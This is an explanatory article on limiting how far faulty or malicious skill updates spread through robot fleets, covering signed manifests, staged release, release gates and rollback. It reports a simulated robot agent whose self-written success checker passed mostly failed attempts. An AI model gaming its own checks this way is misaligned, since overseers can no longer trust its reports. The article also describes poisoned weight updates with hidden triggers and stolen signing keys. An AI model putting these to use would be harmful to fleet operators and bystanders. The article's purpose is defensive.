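# Containing skill updates in robot fleets: signed manifests, staged release and limits on reach

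## How one robot's learned skill reaches a whole fleet

A robot fleet is a group of robots that receive skills or software updates from one another or from a shared source. If one robot learns to grip a wet bottle, its operator can copy that ability to the others, and none of them has to practise. Mistakes spread the same way. Containing skill updates means limiting how many robots a faulty update can reach, and how much harm it can do, before somebody stops it. Most of the tools for this come from two older fields, the security of software updates and the gradual release of new versions of internet services. Nobody appears to have published a deployment or fleet-scale trial that combines all of these tools on robots. Researchers have measured what fleets gain from sharing skills, but the measures for containing a bad skill have mostly been used in other fields or exist only as proposals.

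### Skills as weights and skills as code

A learned skill is a behaviour that a learning system produced and that a robot can call on. *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) found five senses of "skill" in the literature, from a hidden setting inside a neural network to a priced item in an online shop. How faults spread depends on the form in which a fleet keeps the skill, and there are two main forms.

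A learned skill can be stored as a set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts inside a neural network. The network acts as a policy, which *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines as the controller that turns what a robot currently observes into its next motor command. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, large networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. OpenVLA, an open model of this kind, has about 7 billion weights.

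The other form is code. A large language model writes a short program that calls ready-made functions for seeing, planning and grasping, and the robot runs the program. An engineer can read such a skill and compare two versions line by line.

### How a skill travels

The recent large experiments use central training. The simplest example is *SOP* (2026), a system for improving policies while robots work. The robots run the current policy and upload recordings. A cloud server adjusts the weights using a batch of new and old recordings, streams the new policy to every robot, and repeats the process. The published algorithm does not test the new policy before streaming it. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) used a similar loop on 16 two-armed robots and eight tasks, including restocking groceries, and one shared policy reached an average success rate of 95%. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*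 (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) points out that every update in that system requires sending the complete model to every robot. A fault in the central copy would therefore reach the whole fleet in one round of downloads.

A shared skill library spreads skills more slowly. NVIDIA's *Auto Discover /skills for Robots* describes ASPIRE, a system in which a language model writes a control program, runs it and records each call for perception, planning or grasping. When the program fails, the model searches those records for the cause, repairs the code and runs it again. If the fix works, it goes into the library, where the model can look it up for later tasks. Skills from simulation also helped the model program a real robot with a different body. It needed less computation to reach its first success and had a higher success rate afterwards. NVIDIA acknowledges that entries may become stale,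 too specific or misleading as the library grows. A bad entry has no effect until the model retrieves it for a task, but the model can then copy parts of it into a new program under a new name. To find such programs, an operator needs the skill's lineage, which records the data, parent versions and tests behind the skill and anything later built from it.

Weight averaging suits fleets whose raw recordings are too large or too private to upload. Each robot trains its own copy of the policy and sends only the result. In the simplest scheme the server then computes

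w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n_k w_k) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_k),

where w₁ to w_k are the weights from k robots and n₁ to n_k are the numbers of examples on which each of them trained. The average goes back to everybody. Nguyen and colleagues describe a related experiment in which four robotic arms kept their data local, sent model updates to a central server and jointly learned to open a door they had not met before, which a policy from a single robot could not do. The server never sees the examples behind a contribution, so it has less to go on if one of them is bad.

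Robots can also pass skills to each other directly, or their owners can download them from a marketplace. Direct exchange was tested long ago in a simulated hunting game, where agents that shared experiences or whole policies learned faster than agents working alone, though they ended up about equally good. Marketplaces are newer. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, runs UniStore, which offers one-tap motion packages for several of its humanoid and four-legged robots. Jena and colleagues note that everything in it is static playback, meaning the robot repeats a fixed motion and does not adapt it to the room. That limits both how useful and how harmful the packages can be. The same limits may not apply to a later store full of skills that do adapt, possibly from authors the buyer has never heard of.

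### What a fleet gains: 96 robots and a phone box

The clearest measurement of the benefit comes from *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), whose method is called Collective Experience Learning. The robots were all two-armed AgiBot G2s. Human demonstrations and corrections produced a starting policy for each task. After that, operators monitored safety, reset the tables and marked each attempt as a success or a failure, but did not show the robots what to do.

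The learning step uses both successful and failed attempts. When a robot fails, the software takes up to three seconds of recording from just before the end of the attempt and searches the fleet's pool of successes for segments with similar camera images and joint positions. Training then draws on those segments more often, so one robot's failure can increase the use of another robot's success in training. The fleet receives the updated weights while it continues working.

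The largest training fleet, 96 robots, worked on packing a phone, its case, a charger, a cable and a manual into a box and closing the lid, which takes two to three minutes. Success on that task rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The other four tasks used smaller training fleets, with 16 robots for three of them and 32 for the fourth. Across all five tasks, the final policies succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of trials. Each success rate comes from 120 trials split between two robots that had supplied no training data, so the learned weights carried over to other machines. A flaw in the weights would presumably carry over just as readily, at least between robots of the same model.

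The experiment measured the benefit of sharing but did not release a bad policy to see how far it would spread. The paper does discuss containing faults, but only crashed software, dropped connections and failing hardware. The fleet lost 1.3% of its time to 30 such incidents on 22 robots in one working day. Nguyen and colleagues compared ten works on sharing robot experience or skills and found none that examined how unsafe updates could spread.

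Two side results bear on containment. First, with only eight robots contributing, training made the policy worse than its starting point on phone packing and on a stool-assembly task, so even a working system run by competent people can produce an update that makes the policy worse. Second, in trials with 16 robots, success was 86.7% when new weights went to the fleet every 500 training steps, 80.0% when they went every 1,500, and lowest, at 75.0%, when they went every 100. Holding updates back may therefore reduce learning somewhat, though with 120 trials per setting the gap between 86.7% and 80.0% could be chance.

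### Why a faulty skill is harder to handle than a software bug

When a programmer changes ordinary software, the change log shows which lines differ, but two versions of a policy may differ in billions of numbers, none of which means anything by itself. Skills written as code only partly avoid this problem. People can read them, but as Jena and colleagues observe, their effect depends on the scene the robot meets, and nobody can predict every scene.

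Testers have to rely on statistics. The 98.3% success rate for phone packing comes from two failures in 120 trials, which at 95% confidence fits a true failure rate of about 0.5% to 6%. A new version may also succeed more often overall but fail at an object that the old one handled well, so Luo and colleagues want each task checked as well as the overall score.

A robot's behaviour also depends on its body. Robots of the same model differ slightly in calibration and wear, and replacing a gripper can invalidate a skill. Differences between models are larger. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a factory humanoid that finds a wrist position for seating a difficult clip. The correction can go into the fleet's policy, but robots with a different hand need an adapted version.

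The standard remedy for bad software is rollback, the return to an earlier approved version. On a robot, rollback restores only the software. It doesn't repair an object the robot has crushed, and a damaged gripper may keep failing under the old version.

### Accident, poisoned data and the malicious publisher

Misbehaviour can enter a skill in different ways, and a defence against one may be useless against another.

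An accidental regression is a new version that is unintentionally worse than the old one, as in the eight-robot result. Errors in judging success are a likely cause. If a detector counts a failed grasp as a success, that grasp joins the examples to imitate, and the next version repeats it. Luo and colleagues report a simulation in which a robot agent saved a program for checking its own success. Of the 699 later attempts that the checker passed, 91% had actually failed. That run ended at 4.6% success, while two sibling runs without the checker reached 15.5% and 23.6%.

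An outsider, or someone who controls a few robots, can poison the learning process by feeding it false examples or false weight updates. Averaging the robots' updates offers weak protection. Among 100 robots with equal shares, one bad update counts for a hundredth of the average, but an attacker can offset this by making the update 100 times larger, unless the server limits the size of contributions. Researchers have proposed filters that look for updates that legitimate training could not plausibly have produced. Ordinary tests may miss the poisoning if the attacker has tied the bad behaviour to a rare trigger, such as a particular label on a box.

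A malicious publisher has the authority to release skills, or has stolen it. The learning process may be sound, but the released file is dangerous. Checking the signature stops an impostor who lacks the key, but not a malicious publisher who holds it. Such a publisher can also supply false test results, or write a skill that behaves well until its trial period ends. Staged release works well against accidents but is weaker against this kind of deception.

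### Three ideas for containment

The signed propagation manifest takes its name from shipping, where a manifest lists a vessel's cargo. Software developers borrowed the word for a file that lists what a release contains. Developers of secure update systems later added a hash, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and a digital signature, which lets anyone with a public key check that the holder of the matching private key approved the file. A propagation manifest would also state which robots may run a skill, under what conditions, until when, and whether they may pass it on. Such manifests are still largely a proposal for robots. Jena and colleagues found no accepted standard for signing or auditing the origin of a robot skill.

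In a canary release, operators of internet services send a small share of their traffic to a new version before the rest. The name refers to the canaries that coal miners took underground because carbon monoxide overcame the birds before it overcame people. In a robot fleet, the canary is a cohort, a limited group of robots chosen to receive the update at the same stage. The new version must run there for a set time, the soak period, and pass a test, or gate, before the next cohort gets it. Parts of this process exist for single robot systems. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) built skill modules with version numbers, a promotion gate and a rollback path, but reported that no run completed a task with the governance layer switched on.

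Cloud engineers use "blast radius", a term from explosives, for the share of a system that one failure can take down. For a skill update, it means the most robots, places and harm that one faulty version can affect before it stops. It depends on cohort size, how fast evidence of a fault arrives, and how fast a halt takes effect. A halt is an order or rule that ends further release and makes robots stop using the skill.

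### An invented fleet of 10,000 robots

Suppose that 10,000 robots each use a grasping skill for 10 hours a day. The fleet then accumulates 100,000 skill-hours daily, where a skill-hour is one robot using the skill for one hour. An incident is an event that the operator has defined before release as evidence of misbehaviour, such as a crushed object. The old version of the skill causes one incident per 20,000 skill-hours. A new version has an unnoticed fault and causes one per 2,000. The operator releases it to 20 robots, then 200, then 2,000 and then all 10,000, where each figure includes the robots from earlier stages.

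| Robots at this stage | Skill-hours per day | Expected incidents per day, old version | Expected incidents per day, faulty version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 20,000 | 1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 5 | 50 |

Without stages, the fault would cause about 50 incidents on its first full day, compared with the usual five. Stages limit the early harm but also the early evidence, because 20 robots running the faulty version produce one incident every ten days on average. A laboratory test would do no better, since 120 trials of two to three minutes each, as in the phone-packing experiment, amount to at most six skill-hours and have about a 0.3% chance of revealing a fault of this size.

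## What a signed manifest says and how a robot checks it

Releasing a new grasping skill to 20 robots protects the fleet only if the other 9,980 do not install it. They might receive it anyway, through a mistake in the release software or from an attacker. A propagation manifest lets each robot check for itself whether it may install a skill. People with approved keys sign the manifest, so nobody else can change its conditions on the way to the robot.

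### A manifest for the grasping skill

The example below is invented. It describes version 14 of the grasping skill at the stage where 200 of the 10,000 robots may run it. The last column shows whether existing update systems, mostly for computers, cars and small connected devices, have a similar field.

| Field | Example | Purpose | In existing systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash and size | 9c41…e07b, 14 GB | Reveals any change to the file | Yes |
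| Version | 14 | Lets the robot refuse older versions | Yes |
| Parent version | 13 | Links the skill to its lineage | Partly |
| Compatible body | Model A2 with gripper G4 | Keeps the skill off other bodies | Yes |
| Calibration | Hand camera accurate to 2 mm, measured in the past week | Keeps the skill off badly adjusted robots | Proposal |
| Required controller | Motion software 5.2 to 5.4 | Prevents a mismatch with the robot's other software | Yes |
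| Permitted cohort | Warehouse group 2 | Limits the release to chosen robots | Partly |
| Maximum number of robots | 200 | Caps the reach of a fault | Proposal |
| Expiry | 15 November 2026 | Ends the permission | Partly |
| Permission to pass on | No | Prevents copying from robot to robot | Proposal |
| Test evidence | Hashes of two test reports | Ties the approval to particular tests | Partly |
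| Rollback target | Version 13 | Names the version to return to | Proposal |
| Signers | Any two of developer, test team and operator | Shows who approved the release | Yes |

The hash ties the manifest to one exact file, so even a harmless change makes the robot refuse it. An operator who compresses the weights to fit a smaller onboard computer creates a new file, which needs its own hash and approval. Attackers can also exploit compression. Sharif's 2026 proposal for signing AI models cites research in which 88.7% of attempts to plant hostile weights in compressed models succeeded, although the models passed standard security checks. A hash that identifies the robot as a whole may not reveal that a skill has changed. The one in *ICAN-DEPLOY* (Qin, Boukhers and colleagues, 2026), for example, covers the names of a robot's skills but not their versions.

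Several of the other fields are routine in car software updates. Uptane, a standard for updating the small computers in a vehicle, recommends a release counter that rises with each version and a list of the hardware models that can use the file. It also requires the update server to consider conflicts between files, which is the purpose of the "required controller" field. The Internet Engineering Task Force is drafting a manifest for smaller connected devices. *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format for the Software Updates* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) describes a file that covers where the code is, which devices it applies to and how cryptography protects it. An older draft by Moran required a rising sequence number to stop attackers from reinstalling old firmware.

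Uptane has narrower versions of other manifest fields. It assigns a file to one car computer at a time, by serial number, and has no named cohorts. Its signed files have expiry dates, but a computer checks the date only while updating, so software already installed keeps running after that date. In the example, robots would have to stop using version 14 on 15 November unless somebody renewed the permission, so expiry would be one way to stop a skill.

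The rollback target would create an exception to the rule that update systems refuse lower version numbers. That rule is meant to stop attackers from reinstalling old versions with known security holes, but it also means that an operator who wants to go back must publish the old weights again under a higher number, which takes time and new signatures. With a signed rollback target, a robot could return to version 13 immediately but would still refuse version 12.

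A dishonest participant could ignore the field for permission to pass a skill on more easily than any other. A robot controlled by an attacker can copy version 14 to its neighbours whatever the manifest contains, so the field only works if the receiving robots check it themselves and refuse unpermitted copies. Uptane has a similar rule inside a single car, where the main computer forwards files to smaller ones and each must verify the signed information before installing.

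A manifest with a blast-radius field exists, although not for robots. It is part of NVFLARE, NVIDIA's software for training models across separate sites, which comes with skills for software agents. The program in NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.tool.agent.skill_manifest* (2026) lists each skill's name, version, blast radius and hash, along with the oldest and newest NVFLARE versions the skill works with. It copies the blast radius from the skill's own description, so whoever writes the skill also rates its danger. The program doesn't enforce the rating, and the manifest has no signature, cohort, robot limit or expiry date. In release builds, the hash also leaves out the skill's evaluations and benchmark file, which a fleet would need to include if it wanted to tie approval to test evidence.

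### The robot's check, step by step

Before it receives an update, the robot already stores a list of trusted keys, the number of signatures it requires, the highest version it has accepted, and a record of its own serial number, body and calibration. Most steps in the check below come from Uptane and The Update Framework (TUF), a general specification for secure software updates that Uptane builds on. The rules on calibration, rollback targets, test evidence and passing updates on are added here to cover the proposed manifest fields.

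1. Read the time from a secure clock. If there is none, refuse.
2. Count the trusted keys with a valid signature on the manifest, counting each key once. If there are too few, refuse.
3. If the expiry time has passed, refuse.
4. If the version is lower than the highest one accepted so far, refuse, unless the manifest for the current version names it as the rollback target.
5. Compare the required body, calibration and controller with the robot's own. If any of them differs, refuse.
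6. Look for a signed assignment of this skill to this robot's serial number. If there is none, refuse. If the file comes from another robot, also refuse unless the manifest permits passing on.
7. If the manifest lacks a test report that the fleet's rules demand, refuse.
8. Download the file, stopping at the stated size, and compute its hash. If the hash differs from the one in the manifest, delete the file and refuse.
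9. Save a copy of the current version. Install the new one when the robot is standing still and holding nothing.
10. Send the operator a signed report of the installed version or of the reason for refusing.

When a robot refuses, it keeps the current version and goes straight to step 10. Step 2 counts each key only once because otherwise a thief with one key could sign twice and pass for two people. The size limit in step 8 stops an attacker from filling the robot's storage with an endless download.

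These checks depend on an accurate clock. According to Uptane's *Best Practices*, a vehicle computer without a secure source of time may miss the latest updates, for example because its clock is set too far ahead. A slow clock makes a robot accept expired permissions.

Refusing an update can be unsafe. If version 14 of a skill makes robots crush bottles and version 15 fixes the fault, an attacker who can make robots refuse version 15 keeps them crushing bottles. Under both TUF and Uptane, a failed update should leave the device able to try again, but neither can deliver an update over a blocked connection.

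### Separate signing roles in The Update Framework

Step 2 depends on the robot knowing which keys to trust. The simplest arrangement is one key that signs everything, but anyone who steals that key controls the fleet. The Update Framework (TUF) instead divides the signing among four roles, each with its own keys. Work on TUF began in 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install and update Linux software.

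- The root role signs a list of the keys that belong to each role. Devices leave the factory with a trusted copy of this list.
- The targets role signs the list of approved files with their hashes and sizes. It can delegate part of this job, for example by letting a gripper maker approve skills for its own gripper and nothing else.
- The snapshot role signs a list of the current versions of all those target lists, so that an attacker cannot combine old and new lists that never belonged together.
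- The timestamp role signs a short statement, renewed often, that contains the hash of the newest snapshot.

The timestamp lets robots detect when someone is withholding updates. An attacker who controls a warehouse's connection could keep sending the genuine files for version 14 after version 15 has come out. Every signature would be valid and no version number would go down. But if the operator renews the timestamp every hour and each one lasts a day, the warehouse's last timestamp will expire within a day, showing that something is wrong. TUF doesn't specify the response, so whoever uses it must decide whether a robot should carry on with version 14, switch to a simpler skill or stop work.

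Each role can require several signatures. An operator might give root keys to five people and require three of them to sign, so someone who stole two keys still could not sign for the role. The specification also calls for keeping nearly all keys offline. The timestamp key has to be online because a program uses it around the clock, but it cannot approve a file.

To replace a stolen key, the root role signs a new list that omits it. When the root keys themselves change, the new list needs enough signatures from both the old and the new keys. If the old list required two signatures and the new one requires three, then two old keys and three new ones must sign. A robot that has spent months in storage downloads every list it missed and checks them in order. According to TUF, if attackers steal enough root keys to meet the signature requirement, it is safest to assume that they have taken over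 the affected machines, and a safe recovery is nearly impossible.

### Uptane's two repositories

Each car needs its own selection of files, depending on its parts and what it already runs, and TUF by itself did not give car makers a secure way to provide this. To make the selection on demand, a server needs an online signing key, which attackers can reach. Keeping the keys offline is safer, but then the maker cannot tailor updates to each car. *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017) describes earlier systems as forcing a choice between security and tailored updates, and proposes using two repositories instead.

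The Image repository identifies valid files using signed information. People run it, change it fairly rarely, and sign with offline keys. The Director repository is an automated service that assigns files to vehicles. It has online keys and a private database of every vehicle and its computers. A car's main computer downloads signed information from both repositories and installs a file only if its name, length and hashes match in both, along with any other entries required to match, such as the hardware list and the release counter.

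Uptane lets smaller computers check only the Director's signed list if they cannot manage the full comparison. It does not allow computers that can do neither to take updates over the air. On a robot, the controller of a single finger might be too weak for the full comparison, so it would depend on the robot's main computer to compare the two repositories.

### One stolen key

Suppose the robot fleet uses this design, with a single online key signing everything the Director issues from day to day, and a thief copies that key.

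The thief first tries to send the robots a hostile file. Its signature is valid, but the robots refuse it because the Image repository has no matching entry. An old version with a known fault does have an entry, but the robots reject it because its release counter is too low. They also reject a skill for a different gripper because it fails the hardware comparison. These checks work only if the operator uses the counter and the hardware list, which Uptane recommends but does not require.

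The thief can still keep an urgent repair from the fleet by telling every robot that there is nothing new. The thief can also assign version 14 to all 10,000 robots. No check in the standard design would fail, because version 14 is genuine, compatible and newer than what most robots run. A staged release depends on the Director to choose which robots get the update, and the thief now controls that choice.

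The operator could close this gap by putting the permitted serial numbers into the part of the file information that must match in both repositories. The thief could not then extend the list without the offline keys, but a person would have to take out those keys at every stage. That seems bearable with four stages per release, but it would not suit a fleet that changes its weights every few minutes, as the central training systems do.

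Once the operator notices the theft, the holders of the Director's root keys sign a new list of trusted keys. Robots stop trusting the stolen key when they receive this list, so robots that are offline continue to trust it until they reconnect.

A stolen key from the Image side is less useful if two of three signers must approve each file. If one signature is enough, the thief also needs access to upload the file and a Director that will assign it. An automatic Director might well assign it, since the file looks like an ordinary new version. Uptane assumes that an attacker may control one of the two repositories, but not both.

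### Signing machine-learning models

Tools made for signing models are recent. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced a tool that signs and verifies models of any format and size. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) turned the tool's signature format into a specification that June. Adoption has started with large catalogues of models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle has also integrated the format.

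The tool can use ordinary key pairs or Sigstore, a service that saves developers from having to guard a key for years. The developer logs in with an existing account, Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties the login to a signing key, and a public log records the signature. To verify a model, the user states whose signature to expect and which login service should have confirmed that identity, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows with a pair of commands. A company can use the log to find signatures that somebody else made in its name. The log is less useful at a site with no internet connection, but such a site could still use key pairs, because OpenSSF keeps the same hashing method and signature format for both options.

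A model signature shows where a skill came from and whether it has been altered, but not how it was made. In-toto records how software was made, using signed statements about each step. One statement might confirm which data went into training, and another which computer ran the tests. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, works towards tamper-proof records about models. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, the software developer ralphbean points out that model signatures, build records and lists of components and training data can all take the form of in-toto statements. These statements could supply the test-evidence and parent-version fields of a propagation manifest, but the manifest would still need separate fields for where a skill may go and on how many robots.

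### Whose signature counts across company borders

Somebody has to decide which publishers to trust. A car's manufacturer is at the top of its chain of approval, but a robot may have an arm from one company, a gripper from another and skills from a third. The hospital or warehouse that runs the robot may also answer to a regulator that none of those companies deals with.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* that each site's operator, rather than a central authority, should decide which publishers to trust. Sites have different regulators, so the same robot arm may need a different list of approved publishers in a hospital than in a warehouse. Some sites have no internet connection, so they cannot check a signature with an outside authority. A typical operator has one or two engineers for dozens of robots, too few to run a certificate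 system. Trusting the wrong publisher is also worse for a robot than for a server, because a bad installation can injure someone.

In their design, a site computer called a bridge installs the skills. It keeps a folder with one small file for each trusted publisher, containing that publisher's public key. An engineer adds a publisher by copying a file into the folder and removes one by deleting it. Each skill comes as an archive with a separate signature file, and in strict mode the bridge accepts it if

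Verify(pk, SHA256(m), σ) is true, and pk ∈ T,

where m is the archive, σ the signature, pk the publisher's public key and T the set of keys in the folder. The first condition shows that the archive has not changed since the key's holder signed it, and the second that this site trusts the holder. The shared shop, or registry, does not check signatures. It stores the archives and refuses to replace a version after publication, and a site with no connection can use a USB stick in its place.

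Two details would need to change before this could carry a propagation manifest. First, the signature covers the archive but not the signature file, so somebody could alter the signing date in that file without invalidating the signature. A cohort or an expiry date would therefore have to go inside the archive. Second, unless an engineer turns on strict mode, the bridge installs unsigned skills and skills from unknown publishers with only a warning, though it always rejects a skill that has changed since signing.

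In their multi-site experiment, Qin and colleagues connected three bridges to one registry of five skills. Publisher A had signed three of the skills, and publishers B and C had signed one each. The bridge that trusted A and B accepted four skills, the one that trusted A and C accepted a different four, and the one that trusted only C accepted one. The researchers then added a hostile publisher. All three bridges refused its skill until someone put the publisher's key into one bridge's folder. That bridge then accepted the skill, while the other two still refused it. The sites were separate copies of the installation software on a laptop, and the experiment used no robots.

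They also ran 5,000 simulated attacks, 1,000 of each of five types. The bridge stopped every skill from an unknown publisher, every altered skill, every forged signature and every skill from a publisher whose key the engineer had removed. These perfect scores follow from the rule above, so they mainly confirm that the software follows it. The fifth type of attack offered a genuine old version of a skill. The bridge stopped 96.6% of these when an engineer had set a minimum version, but none without that setting, which is off by default. The 34 that got through despite the minimum had version names with stray spaces or endings such as those for test releases, which the software compared wrongly.

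Further trials required two or three signatures from three parties, such as the manufacturer, the customer and a regulator. The results for the five attacks did not change. The main reason to require more signatures is to protect against a thief who has stolen one trusted key. None of the five attacks involves such a theft, so this benefit is supported only by argument. The extra signatures add little overhead. Three signatures enlarge the signature file from 457 to 1,200 bytes and make checking a large batch about two and a half times slower, though a single check takes a fraction of a millisecond.

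Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their design has no public log in which a publisher could spot a signature it never made, no revocation list that reaches every site, and no command for replacing a key. An engineer has to delete a stolen key from every bridge by hand, which Qin and colleagues consider adequate for a household robot but not for a warehouse with 1,000 robots. If the fleet of 10,000 had 200 bridges and each took 15 minutes, one engineer would need 50 hours, during which the thief could still install skills wherever the key remained. The signature file also has no expiry date, so a bridge cannot detect that someone is withholding newer versions.

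Their case is strong against a single public authority like the one Sigstore relies on. It is weaker against TUF, which a company could set up with its own root keys and no outside authority. A folder of keys is plainly easier to run than TUF's four signing roles, but the researchers did not test either system with the small teams they have in mind. A larger operator might reasonably combine the two, with its own root keys for the fleet and a short list of outside publishers at each site.

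### A faulty skill with a correct signature

A valid signature shows who approved a file and that it has not changed since, but not that the skill works. In the invented fleet example, a short laboratory test would almost certainly miss the fault in version 14, so the developer, the test team and the operator could all sign it in good faith, and every robot in the cohort would correctly accept it.

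Attackers have used the same weakness, and Qin and colleagues discuss two well-known cases. In 2020, attackers got into the system that SolarWinds used to build its network software, and about 18,000 customers received updates with hostile code under the company's genuine signature. In the other case, someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years gaining the trust of the XZ Utils project, whose compression software many Linux systems use, and then added a backdoor to two releases. A Microsoft engineer discovered it by accident in 2024 while looking into a slow login program. Checking signatures could not have stopped either attack. Hostile code inside a trusted package is also outside Uptane's scope.

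Requiring a second signer would have made the XZ attack harder, but only if that person had read the code. This works for skills written as programs, but a policy made of weights can't be reviewed by reading it. An independent signer would have to rerun the tests, preferably on different robots, to avoid relying on the first signer's word.

The signature also stops being informative if the skill changes after installation. The marketplace skills that Jena and colleagues describe do not adapt, but if a robot did adjust version 14 to its own gripper, the adjusted file would have a new hash and no approval. The operator would have to forbid such learning, limit it to a few settings listed in the manifest, or accept that the signature covers only the skill as first installed.

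### Counting the robots

The limit of 200 robots is the only field that a robot cannot check alone. Every robot gets the same manifest with the same valid signatures, and none can determine whether it would be the 200th to install the skill or the 2,000th, so someone has to keep a count of installations that the robots can rely on.

Uptane has most of the parts for this. The Director's database lists every vehicle, and the vehicles send signed reports of what they have installed. Each report includes a new number so that an attacker cannot resend an old one. The standard lets whoever builds the system choose what to install, so an operator could add a rule that stops at 200.

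The rule should count permissions issued, not installations reported. Suppose the limit is 200 robots, 190 have reported installing version 14, and another 60 have permission but are offline. A count of reports would leave room for ten more, even though 250 robots could already run the skill or install it when they reconnect. A permission should stay in the count until it expires or the robot confirms that it has removed the file.

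Companies may not share a database, and competitors may not want to. They could instead divide the limit in advance, for example into 50 robots for each of four companies. The total would then stay within 200 without any exchange of data, provided each company counts honestly, but no company could use places that another left unfilled.

A simpler method is to list the 200 serial numbers in the manifest and sign the list with offline keys. Each robot looks for its own number, so the length of the list limits how many robots can install the update. Even a thief with the Director's key could not add a robot. But the signers must sign a new list whenever a listed robot breaks down and must be replaced.

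## Tests before a skill leaves its first robot

The signers of version 14 of the grasping skill rely on two test reports, whose hashes are in the manifest. The reported tests are the first gate, which the skill must pass before it leaves the robot or simulator where its developers made it.

Every new set of weights needs its own test, even if the training method has not changed. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, three runs of one training method on one simulated task reached best success rates of 23.3%, 70.0% and 73.3%. The runs differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that set a program's random choices.

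### What a gate compares

A gate usually compares the candidate with the version now in use, on held-out trials, which are situations that neither version met in training. Running both versions guards against changes in the test itself. If the lights in the test room are dim that day, both scores will probably fall, and the difference between them still means something. A simple rule promotes the candidate if

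candidate's score ≥ (1 − t) × current version's score,

where t is a tolerance. The rule needs some tolerance because even the same version rarely scores the same twice. The tolerance also lets a slow decline through. With t at 10%, five versions in a row could each score 9% below the one before, and all would pass. The fleet would end up with 62% of its original score. Comparing each candidate with a fixed older version as well would catch this.

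An average score can hide a loss of safety as easily as a loss of skill with one object. A candidate might pack boxes faster but sometimes fail to stop when a person reaches in. Testers therefore need to check protected safety behaviours separately, and the candidate must pass those checks whatever its average. For a grasping skill, these behaviours might include limiting force and stopping when a hand enters the workspace.

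A safety check can also go wrong if it measures only safety. *Evolving Skill Modules* tested a governance layer, a software shield that screened each movement of a simulated robot, and judged it by how many violations it prevented. On five single-arm tasks, the shield prevented 98% to 100% of violations, mostly by cancelling the robot's movements. The arm could hardly avoid a forbidden zone in the middle of the workspace, which a safety margin widened to 26 cm across. Across all six tasks, the shield cancelled between 75% and 100% of actions.

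No attempt succeeded with the shield on, but this is weak evidence against the shield, because without it no attempt succeeded on five of the tasks and only one in 50 succeeded on the sixth. A safety test should also require the robot to finish its task. Before the test, testers can check that the shield allows a movement they already know is safe.

### Twelve damaged versions

The same researchers tested a gate by trying to get damaged skills past it. Their simulated robot used two arms to put a peg into a hole. Training produced a new candidate in each of 13 rounds. In rounds 5, 8 and 11, they replaced the candidate with a version whose weights they had damaged with random noise. They repeated this with four random seeds, so they tested each of three release rules on 12 damaged versions.

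| Release rule | How it worked | Damaged versions stopped or reversed | Average drop in reward when a damaged version appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | Every candidate went into use | 0 of 12 | 14.5% |
| Gate | Candidate and current version each ran 30 new trials, and the candidate needed at least 90% of the current version's average reward | 12 of 12 | None |
| Rollback only | Every candidate went into use, and the previous version returned if reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds | 9 of 12 | 17.6% |

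Reward here is the simulator's score for progress towards the goal. The researchers used it instead of success rate because the robot succeeded so rarely that its success rate could have been zero both before and after the damage.

The gate's perfect record doesn't show how it would handle a subtler fault. The researchers chose noise that would cause damage well above the gate's 10% tolerance, and the damaged versions earned between 16.0% and 36.4% less reward. The researchers say this choice nearly guaranteed the result.

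The gate also rejected 22.5% of the candidates that the researchers had not damaged. The rate was zero in two of the runs and 40% and 50% in the other two. Nobody knows how many of these rejections were mistakes, because ordinary training can also make a policy worse. An operator would still have to expect a gate like this to hold back some good updates. Each candidate also required 60 extra trials, which is trivial in a simulator but would take two to three hours on a robot that needs two to three minutes per trial.

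In one run, rollback missed all three damaged versions because they reduced reward by 6.0%, 9.5% and 13.4%, less than the 15% drop that triggers a return to the old version. It missed none in the other runs. When the researchers varied the amount of noise, rollback never reacted to an undamaged version, but it also never reacted to damage that reduced reward by less than 15%. Setting the threshold means deciding how much loss to accept without an alarm. Because rollback acts only after a bad version has been in use, the researchers recommend a gate first, with rollback as a backup.

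The shield was supposed to screen every action, but the training code never connected to it, so it did nothing in these runs, as the paper acknowledges. Its faults therefore didn't distort the results for the gate, but the experiment can't show how the gate and a working shield would perform together. The gate ran in separate experiment software, not in the software that controls the robot.

### Good alone, bad in a sequence

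Robots often use several skills in a row, and each skill starts from wherever the previous one left the robot and the objects. A new grasping skill might hold bottles more securely by the neck but tilt them at an angle that wasn't included in the placing skill's training. The grasping skill would pass its own test, but the robot would start dropping bottles when placing them on the shelf.

*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* reports such a failure at the handover. Four modules took turns controlling the robot on a fixed clock. In one long run, the robot got the peg into the hole but then lost it in 45.0% of attempts, and the peg was still there at the end in only 1.5%. The clock kept passing control to another module, which often failed to hold the peg in place. When the researchers let whichever module got the peg in keep control until the end, average success rose from 3.3% to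 26.7% with the same modules.

An operator who replaces one skill should therefore retest every sequence that uses it, which takes many tests in a large library. In *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, the same four researchers (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) looked for a way to reduce the testing. They used the peg task again, divided it into reaching, grasping, lifting and placing, and trained four versions of each skill. In each paired test, they swapped one skill in a complete sequence for another version and ran the old and new sequences from the same 100 starting positions. The other three skills stayed the same, so a consistent difference had to come from the swap. There were 48 possible swaps.

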